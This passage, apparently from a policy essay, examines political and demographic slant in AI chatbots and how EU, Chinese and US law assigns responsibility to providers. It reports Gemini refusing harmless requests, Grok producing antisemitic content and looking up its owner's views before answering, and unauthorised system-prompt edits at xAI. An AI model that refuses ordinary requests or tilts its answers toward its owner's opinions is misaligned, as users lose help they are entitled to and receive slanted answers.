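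*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests that clearly called for particular people, such as historical figures. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

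Google's attempt to avoid one slant created another. The case is strong evidence that a provider can change how its product represents groups of people, and can do so badly. It is weak evidence about any particular technique, because Raghavan did not say whether the company had tuned the model itself or the instructions around each request. Users noticed the problem because a Black Viking is obvious in an image. A similar overcorrection in text, such as a reference letter that praises women slightly more than equally qualified men, might go unnoticed for months.

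### Grok's changing instructions

Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, several times in 2025. In February, a new instruction blocked results that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

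On 14 May, another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then published the system prompt.

The changes in July were deliberate. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI newly instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. xAI also instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that within days Grok was recommending Hitler as the man to deal with Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed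 the instruction about politically incorrect claims on 8 July but restored a version of it a week later.

The *New York Times* then ran something close to a controlled experiment. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a research centre at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had applied at different times. By 11 July, xAI's changes to the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. Grok's business version, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

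The reporters recreated the earlier versions by changing the instructions, so the test is good evidence that instructions alone can shift a product's politics. It is also evidence that they do so imprecisely. FlowingData (2025) quotes the *Times* as finding that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left, although Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke".

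Grok 4, which xAI released that month, had a slant that the company says it did not intend. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that the model often looked up Musk's views before answering, for example when asked whether people should colonise Mars. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner (The Decoder, 2025). xAI then instructed the model to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok.

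Google's and xAI's interventions show that providers can change a slant within days, but they give little reason to expect that providers will use this power well. In the February and May cases, a single employee apparently made the change without colleagues' approval. Both cases strongly support the objection to concentrating such power in a few companies.

### DeepSeek's answers about China

Deleting a system prompt removes any slant the prompt caused, but DeepSeek's models favour the Chinese government even without a prompt telling them to. The Oversight Board ran the models on American companies' cloud services, with the services' optional filters off and a system prompt that told the models only to be helpful and follow instructions. It asked whether leaders and institutions were doing a good job, whether to support them and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3.2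 gave 60 clear answers about China, all favourable to the authorities. DeepSeek-R1 answered favourably 84 percent of the time about China but only 2 percent of the time about Turkey, so it was not generally reluctant to criticise governments.

The Board did not use DeepSeek's website, so filters there cannot explain these results. The slant must be in the model itself, as Waight and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o also suggested. The Board's test cannot show whether the slant came from the pretraining corpus or from post-training.

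DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other companies can try to remove the slant. In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further on questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity reported that, in its own tests, the new version answered such questions and reasoned about as well as the original. Both versions had learned from the same pretraining corpus, so any difference between them must come from the later training. A provider that did not choose the corpus can therefore still change a model's political answers. It also takes over from the developer in deciding what a fair answer is, as Perplexity did when it chose which subjects to include and which answers to train on.

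### The fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit

Sometimes an AI product's sources change abruptly and nobody outside the company can find out why. Klonick and DiResta (2026) recount in *Invisible Source Skew* that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10 percent to about 2 percent in September 2025. Reddit's stock lost more than a tenth of its value.

Outside analysts proposed two explanations for the fall. Around 11 September, Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, which limited them to the top 10 or 20. If ChatGPT drew on such results, it would have lost access to Reddit pages further down the list. But Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, doubted that this could account for such a large fall and suggested that OpenAI might have deliberately rebalanced its sources. Reddit is unlikely to have withdrawn its pages, because it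 had a licensing deal with OpenAI.

If OpenAI rebalanced the sources, the case is another example of a provider's control. If Google's change was responsible, a different company altered ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI had less control over retrieval than assumed in premise 4.

Reddit's share fell again in August 2026, from an average of 3.83 percent to 0.52 percent, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. This time the fall began the day ChatGPT changed how it turns a question into searches. The timing makes a decision by OpenAI the more likely cause but doesn't prove it.

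### What outsiders can't see

The audits have similar gaps. Researchers can tell from the answers alone that a model departs from a stated standard or that two models differ, but to find out why, they would need to know what the model learned from and how its developer trained it. Zhang and colleagues used market shares only because they had no access to the code in the training data. The Oversight Board could not determine whether any company had deliberately restricted criticism of repressive governments or whether the models had learned this from their training text.

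Outsiders also don't know how many people receive slanted answers. Pagan and colleagues tested models without the personal data and counts of likes that a real feed would use, and the Board tested models directly instead of the chatbots built on them. Providers can see what their users ask and receive. They can also replace a model at any time, which makes earlier audits out of date.

More access allows firmer conclusions. The *Times* could link Grok's answers to particular instructions because it had the old system prompts, and the Board could rule out the filters on DeepSeek's website because other companies can run the model. OpenAI could probably settle the question about Reddit by running the same searches with and without each suspected change and publishing the results.

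## European and Chinese law: duties placed on providers

Outside researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to reveal, and the companies decide which biases to test for. The European Union and China have begun to take some of these decisions away from them. Their AI rules put duties on the companies that train and offer models and add none for people who write web pages. Legislators in two very different political systems have thus reached much the same practical conclusion as Sadeddine and colleagues. Their choice shows whom they expect to be able to regulate, but not that the regulation reduces bias.

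### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks, from a system built on one. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds an interface, instructions and filters to OpenAI's models. Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to bias, and they cover different products.

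| | Applies to | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | Examine the data for harmful biases and correct them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 53 | General-purpose models, with exemptions for open ones | Document the model, respect copyright opt-outs, publish a summary of the training content | August 2025 |
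| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |

Only Article 10 explicitly requires a company to look for bias and correct it. It covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025, *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*). The high-risk areas listed in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* include employment, education, essential services and migration. Software that helps officials assess asylum applications is therefore high-risk, but a chatbot that tells voters whether Denmark's migration policy works is high-risk only if somebody intends it to influence how they vote.

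An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It can test whether the rankings change with the applicant's sex, but it can't examine the billions of pages the model learned from. Article 10 could reduce stereotyping in decisions about jobs and benefits, mainly by requiring providers to test for it, but it will probably have much less effect on pretraining corpora.

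The EU AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. For uses such as hiring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

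The amendments also make some testing easier. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as a person's ethnicity, health or political opinions. Under a new Article 4a, companies may use such information to find and correct bias in any AI system or model, but only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the information once they have corrected the bias. According to The National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the requirement of strict necessity. Outside high-risk systems, the article permits companies to look for bias but does not require them to. Many tests of chatbots don't need this permission, because a researcher can use invented people, such as two applicants who differ only in sex.

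### What developers have to disclose

Article 53 requires developers to prepare documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation covers how they obtained and filtered the training data and any methods they used to detect biases in it. The AI Office can ask for it, but the public can't. Developers must also explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, in enough detail for those companies to meet their own obligations. The employer with the ranking software would benefit from this information. Models released under a free licence are exempt from both requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

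The summary of the training content is public. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that developers must list the websites from which they took the most data. For large companies, this means the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content collected. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the summary's purpose as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A researcher could also use the list to see which newspapers or state broadcasters a developer had drawn on heavily, though measuring bias was not the main aim.

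That researcher would learn much less than what Olmo 3's developers have published voluntarily. A list of domains doesn't show which pages passed the quality filter or how often the developer repeated them. It also wouldn't show most scripted text of the kind Waight and colleagues traced, because that text has spread well beyond official sites.

The copyright duty in Article 53 may increase slant. Developers need a policy for identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text mining, which gives authors a right but no corresponding duty. Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a developer that respects every refusal could have a less reliable corpus. It can make up for this by paying for licences, but the Act doesn't require it to.

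### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to the most capable models, those with systemic risk, which normally means that their training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to help developers comply with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they are meeting their obligations, but according to the 2026 regulation, codes of this kind have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

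The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final code has only four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, in areas such as non-discrimination, freedom of expression and democratic processes. A company could conclude that its model poses no systemic risk in these areas and take no further action on them.

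Harmful manipulation comes closest to political slant, but the code defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, for instance by targeting large populations with persuasion or deception. This would cover a foreign government's use of a chatbot to swing a Danish election, but not a chatbot's slight lean against restrictive migration policy that results from its training data.

A separate chapter on transparency contains a form for documenting a model, on which the developer describes how it dealt with identifiable biases in its training data. A developer that did nothing can say so. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the Act.

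EU lawmakers have been much firmer about a harm that is easier to define. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers are in breach if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The regulation's examples of such measures include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, designing safe prompts and filtering outputs. Much the same tools appear in premise 4, and lawmakers evidently accept that providers have them. They have not required providers to use them against political slant, perhaps because there is no comparable agreement on what a chatbot should say about migration.

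### Is a chatbot a search engine?

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Until then, only Google Search and Bing were in that category.

According to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission published the figure without endorsing how OpenAI counted users. The figure was more than three times the threshold and a third higher than OpenAI had reported for the previous six months.

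The legal dispute was over whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns "results in any format". In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it searches the web. They reasoned that a written summary is a format, and that ChatGPT does not need to reach every page, since Google indexes only a fraction of the web. They also pointed to a passage in the AI Act that describes chatbots which search websites and combine what they find into one answer.

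Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is weaker for answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone. They compared training to indexing, because both prepare a large part of the web for later questions. But an index records where each piece of information came from, which they acknowledged a trained model usually can't do. The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to indexed information. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) took a similar functional view of chatbots but relied mainly on their ability to scan websites.

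The Commission chose a middle course, calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web (statement quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). This leaves some doubt about whether the rest of the product is covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which may include the chat function.

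The DSA covers ChatGPT's answer to the question about Denmark if ChatGPT searches the web first, but the position is less clear if it answers from memory, even though the user asked the same question and post-training shaped both answers. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 46 percent of queries, so the distinction affects many answers. It would make little sense for OpenAI to look for political slant in only one kind of answer.

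### What the designation could reveal

Press reports give different deadlines for OpenAI to comply. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* gave the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The extra duties therefore do not yet bind OpenAI, and nobody can measure their effect.

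OpenAI will have to assess the risks ChatGPT creates for fundamental rights, elections and public security, among other things, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should also cover media pluralism, including how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers' visibility. This would fill a gap in OpenAI's own test of political bias, which left out web search. OpenAI would then have to consider, for example, whether ChatGPT persistently ignored Danish newspapers on one side of the migration debate.

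An independent auditor must check each year whether the company has met its obligations, which is different from checking whether its answers are balanced. An auditor can find that OpenAI properly assessed a risk to elections without taking a view on what ChatGPT should say about asylum.

Researcher access could do more to answer the questions that outside audits have left open. Vetted researchers who study systemic risks or the measures against them will be able to request internal data. They might find out how many people received answers that relied on a particular outlet, or why ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell sharply in September 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But access can be hard to get. According to PPC Land, researchers had withdrawn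 six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its global revenue. Enforcement is slow compared with how often companies replace their models. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and imposed a fine of €200 million in May 2026. At that speed, a decision about a slant in ChatGPT could concern a model that OpenAI had withdrawn a year earlier. It could still change OpenAI's testing procedures, which last longer than any one model. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok, opened in January 2026, may give an early indication of how it will apply the DSA to AI answers.

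### The provider as producer in Chinese law

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibility of a producer of online information content, a category that earlier Chinese rules used for people and organisations that make or publish material online. A company is therefore responsible for its chatbot's text much as a blogger is responsible for a post, even if the model picked up a statement from somebody else's page.

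The DSA, by contrast, classes ChatGPT as an intermediary, a category meant for services that pass on or store other people's material. The Chinese classification describes a chatbot more accurately, because a chatbot composes its answers. That classification also gives the provider much more responsibility. A Chinese provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

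The Measures also require providers to train on data from lawful sources and to take effective steps to make that data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A draft from April 2023 would have required them to guarantee these qualities, which no company that trains on billions of web pages could do.

Article 4 requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation, health and other grounds when they design algorithms, choose training data, train models and offer services. This duty to prevent discrimination covers nearly every stage at which researchers have found that a company can influence bias. As written, it goes further than anything in the AI Act because it applies to ordinary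 chatbots as well as hiring software.

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, since succeeded by a national standard, that shows how providers can meet both demands with the same procedures. The document lists 31 risks, of which eight concern socialist values and nine concern discrimination. A developer must check each source before training on it and reject the whole source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. If one article in fifteen on a foreign news site calls for an end to one-party rule, and the authorities regard those articles as subversive, the developer cannot use the rest of the site either. The finished model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should not answer and at most 5 percent of those it should.

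Checking sources, testing answers and retraining the model can reduce stereotypes about women or suppress criticism of the government, depending on who writes the list of risks and whether anyone can challenge it. The Measures may help explain why DeepSeek's models favour the Chinese authorities, though much of the Chinese text available for training also favours them. Other laws restrict what Chinese authors publish, and the government scripts part of the press. A Chinese developer may therefore collect slanted text that the state has ordered and then face penalties if it corrects the slant.

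European law has no comparable list of political views that a chatbot must uphold. Companies can also contest decisions in court, as Amazon and Zalando did when the Commission designated them. But the Commission, which enforces the DSA, is also a political body. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that officials could use broad terms such as public security to press companies to suppress lawful opinions. Verfassungsblog focuses more on the risk that American trade threats could make the Commission too lenient. It suggests considering independent oversight, which would help with both problems.

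### Slanted framing and the case for competition

Suppose ChatGPT answers the question about Denmark with four paragraphs on hardship among refugees and one sentence on the fall in arrivals, and every statement is true. Kuenzler and Schmid call the systematic favouring of some social, cultural or political perspectives "communication bias", and argue in *Shaping Minds with Machines* that neither the AI Act nor the DSA addresses it directly. The AI Act's strongest rules apply before release, and the DSA deals mainly with illegal content and broad risks to society. Either law may reduce slanted framing, but only as a by-product.

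This criticism is largely right, though the designation of ChatGPT has weakened part of it. Kuenzler and Schmid wrote in 2025 that most generative AI products would not qualify for the DSA's strictest duties. Those duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, one of the most widely used of these products. A pattern of one-sided answers before an election could then count as a risk to civic discourse, but a single slanted answer would not. A chatbot with fewer users in the EU could give the same answer without its provider having to assess that risk.

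Kuenzler and Schmid do not want regulators to prescribe balanced content, because they fear this would turn companies into editors and expose them to political pressure. They would instead increase competition, so that people can choose among models with different leanings. One way is to bring language models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online services, which prohibits certain companies from favouring their own products. Such a prohibition would suit cases like Gemini's replacement of a free speech-recognition tool with Google's paid service.

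Competition will do less to reduce a slant that most models share, such as the opposition to restrictive migration policy that Ceron and colleagues found. A new company that trains on the same web pages may well produce a model with the same slant. Competition is more promising where products already differ, as they do in their willingness to write satire about foreign rulers, if users know about the difference.

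Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 EU decision lets chatbots with search functions qualify for access to Google's search data. Smaller companies could use the data to find more relevant pages, though they would also pick up some of the bias in what Google users click on. The Digital Services Act (DSA) will be less of an obstacle for new entrants, because its heaviest duties start at 45 million users. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million, with the higher figure covering a single year.

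Kuenzler and Schmid also want users to have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers. This could correct for things that engineers in California overlook, such as the terms in which Danes discuss integration. But they also warn that answers tailored to users' preferences can create echo chambers. Individual settings could have that effect, since someone who can choose which newspapers her chatbot uses may choose only those she already trusts. A panel of users with opposing views would avoid this better than individual settings.

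They also propose regular audits of models' political leaning, for example with GermanPartiesQA, which compares models' answers with the positions of German parties. They want independent researchers to have access to the models, and authorities to be able to act on users' complaints and require changes to a product's design. Published measurements would let users and journalists judge a slant themselves. Orders to change a design are more dangerous, because they would let an authority decide what counts as a balanced answer about migration, and Chinese regulators already have a similar power.

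## United States law: when is reducing bias a distortion?

American authorities also focus on the companies that train and offer models, but they disagree about what those companies must do. Under a new Colorado law, a court can hold a developer partly liable when software the developer sold for hiring discriminates against an applicant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, warned in July 2026 that a developer that quietly changes its model's output to avoid such liability may be deceiving its customers. A change made to avoid liability under state law could therefore violate federal law.

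### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. As Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes, the agency's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do. For example, one company had claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

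The new theory starts with how companies market their AI systems. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Customers who read such claims expect the system to try to give the best answer. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, quotes a passage of the draft in which the FTC also treats accuracy as an unstated part of many requests. For example, someone who asks how many refugees in Denmark found work wants the true figure, even if they don't say so.

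The FTC argues that the company has misled those customers if it has trained the model to pursue some other aim without telling them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026) quotes the agency's main example, a company that secretly trains a model to correct what its developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

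The FTC does not object to hallucinations, which are false statements that result from the limits of the technology, unless a company misrepresents how often they occur. A company may also put another aim ahead of accuracy if it tells people. But a sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and a single notice may not be enough if later advertising contradicts it. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

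The proposal responds to a real problem. Grok's users, for instance, could not tell from an answer that an instruction was blocking results critical of Musk and Trump. PPC Land reports that the FTC also cites a figure, taken from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, that over 90 percent of users do not check AI answers further. The FTC would not ban slanted chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that a company may build a "woke" chatbot if it does not suggest that the chatbot is anything else. But the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in ordinary advertising, so a company could break such a promise without knowing it had made one.

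The proposal responds to Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump directed the FTC in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out Colorado. The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on 7 July and accepted comments until 31 July. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC intends to apply Section 5, and the agency would still have to persuade a court in each case.

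### What Colorado asks of developers and employers

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, gave companies broad duties to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The state repealed and replaced it in May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services.

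| | Developer | Deployer, such as an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tell deployers about intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and how to monitor and review the output | Tell people that it uses the technology |
| After an important update | Notify deployers | No separate duty |
| After a decision that harms someone | No separate duty | Explain the decision and the technology's role within 30 days; on request, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider |
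| In a discrimination lawsuit | Bear its share of the fault, if the deployer used the product as intended | Bear its share of the fault |

Both must also keep records for at least three years. None of these duties requires a developer to test for bias or remove it, as Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will. A developer that never tests its software may have fewer "known limitations" to report.

The pressure to reduce bias comes instead from the lawsuits in the last row. The new law confirms that people can sue developers as well as employers under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, but it does not create a new kind of discrimination claim. It requires courts to divide the fault between the developer and the employer. A developer is liable only if the employer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to make the other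 pay for its own discrimination, but a developer that supplied the required documentation can use one to protect itself against uses it never intended.

Colorado's law doesn't cover most ordinary chatbots. It excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in plain language, if nobody markets or configures it for decisions of this kind and its usage policy forbids them. The law therefore doesn't apply to a slanted answer about Denmark's migration policy, however many people read it.

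Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties of disclosure and review, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. xAI challenged the earlier law in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court then barred the attorney general from enforcing that law or any amendment to it until he has finished writing rules and the court has ruled.

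Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October and that a hearing on the rules was due on the 26th. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have since asked the attorney general to reconsider his proposals, partly because companies would have little time to comply.

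### Why the FTC sees a conflict

The disagreement is mainly about disparate impact, which occurs when a test applied equally to everyone produces worse results for one group. Suppose an employer buys software to predict how well programmers will perform, then interviews everyone who scores above a certain level. Thirty of every 100 men pass, but only 18 of every 100 women. The women's pass rate is 60 percent of the men's, and US regulators have traditionally treated anything below 80 percent as a warning sign. The developer could reach 80 percent by raising women's scores until 24 in 100 pass.

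The employer asked for the applicants with the best predicted performance. If the developer raised the women's scores to avoid a lawsuit without telling the employer, the FTC would say that the developer had deceived the employer and that obeying state law was no excuse. The agency also argues that a state law that forces companies to deceive their customers is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so. In a footnote, the agency acknowledges that Colorado has revised its law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

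This reasoning assumes that the original scores are accurate, but they may not be. The software may have learned from managers' past ratings of their staff. If those managers underrated women, a woman who scores slightly below the pass mark may be as good a programmer as a man who scores slightly above it, and raising her score makes the prediction more accurate. If the managers were fair, the same change makes it less accurate. The employer can't tell which is true from the scores alone. It would need a measure of the work itself that doesn't depend on the managers' opinions, such as the number of faults found in each programmer's code.

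The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, makes a similar objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. It accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. Some of the FTC's language invites that criticism, but its legal theory does not depend on the claim. If the adjustment improves the prediction, the employer gets what it asked for and has not been deceived.

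The argument is weakest where it moves from Colorado's law to deception, because the law does not require developers to hide anything. A developer could raise the scores, tell the employer, and comply with both state and federal law. In an earlier letter to the FTC, TechFreedom pointed out that nothing in the text of Section 5 overrides state law, and that courts have long upheld state rules on unfair practices unless they cannot be reconciled with the federal law. Courts also recognise a looser kind of conflict, in which a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could claim this kind of conflict by arguing that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. In July, PPC Land noted that no federal court had yet ruled on the theory.

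### Rules for models the government buys

The federal government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". As an example of the problem, it cites an AI model, apparently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

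The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to obtain documents from the vendor, including its usage policy and a summary of how the model was built and tested. Vendors must also give government staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets vendors comply by being open about any ideological judgements, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, without having to hand over the model's weights. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

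In practice this is largely a duty to document, which most big developers can meet without retraining anything. The order is less even-handed than the word "neutrality" implies. The ideas it lists as ideological, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", all come from one side of American politics. A model that inserted conservative dogma into its answers would also break the rule as written, but a vendor reading the order would worry first about the ideas it lists. Few companies would want to train separate models for the government and the public, so a condition meant for federal contracts could also affect the answers the public gets.

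### Who may judge whether an answer is accurate?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the digital civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal. They argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because post-training always involves someone choosing what a good answer looks like. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but they see no clear way to call a whole model, or a search engine's ranking, accurate. Their argument is persuasive where there is no neutral reference point, as with the merits of Danish migration policy. It is much weaker against the FTC's own example, in which a company overrides facts that anyone could check.

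Their main objection is that the First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. The three groups believe that a developer's choices deserve the same protection. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must drop any hidden agenda or print a prominent notice about it.

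Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is pursuing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That would be a good answer if, for example, a company advertised that its chatbot had no political instructions but the system prompt contained several, because the FTC could prove the deception without examining the chatbot's answers. But if the company had promised only to be "accurate", the agency would have to show that the answers were slanted, so a government official would have to decide what counts as a fair account of a topic such as migration.

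Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a teenage user, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case. If other courts agreed, developers would lose part of the protection that the three groups claim for them, though users' right to receive information might still apply.

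The notice that the FTC wants raises a separate problem. The government can generally make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", such as what a product contains, but Public Knowledge and its partners regard a statement that the company has put ideology above accuracy as a forced confession. They would accept rules requiring developers to publish system prompts or standard technical descriptions of their models, because those are facts. Such rules would have exposed xAI's changes to Grok much sooner, but they would not reveal a slant that comes from training, such as the one the Oversight Board found in DeepSeek's models with a neutral prompt.

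The groups also fear that the FTC will influence companies just by threatening to investigate them. They note that the government took no action against xAI over Grok, while Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. That dispute also concerned Anthropic's terms for military use, so the comparison is imperfect. But the FTC concedes that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw", and a vague standard gives a lot of power to whoever enforces it. A future commission could apply the same theory to a model's answers on vaccines or the climate.

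Not all commenters were hostile. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, agrees that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for medical decisions and financial and legal guidance.

### Section 230 and chatbot defamation

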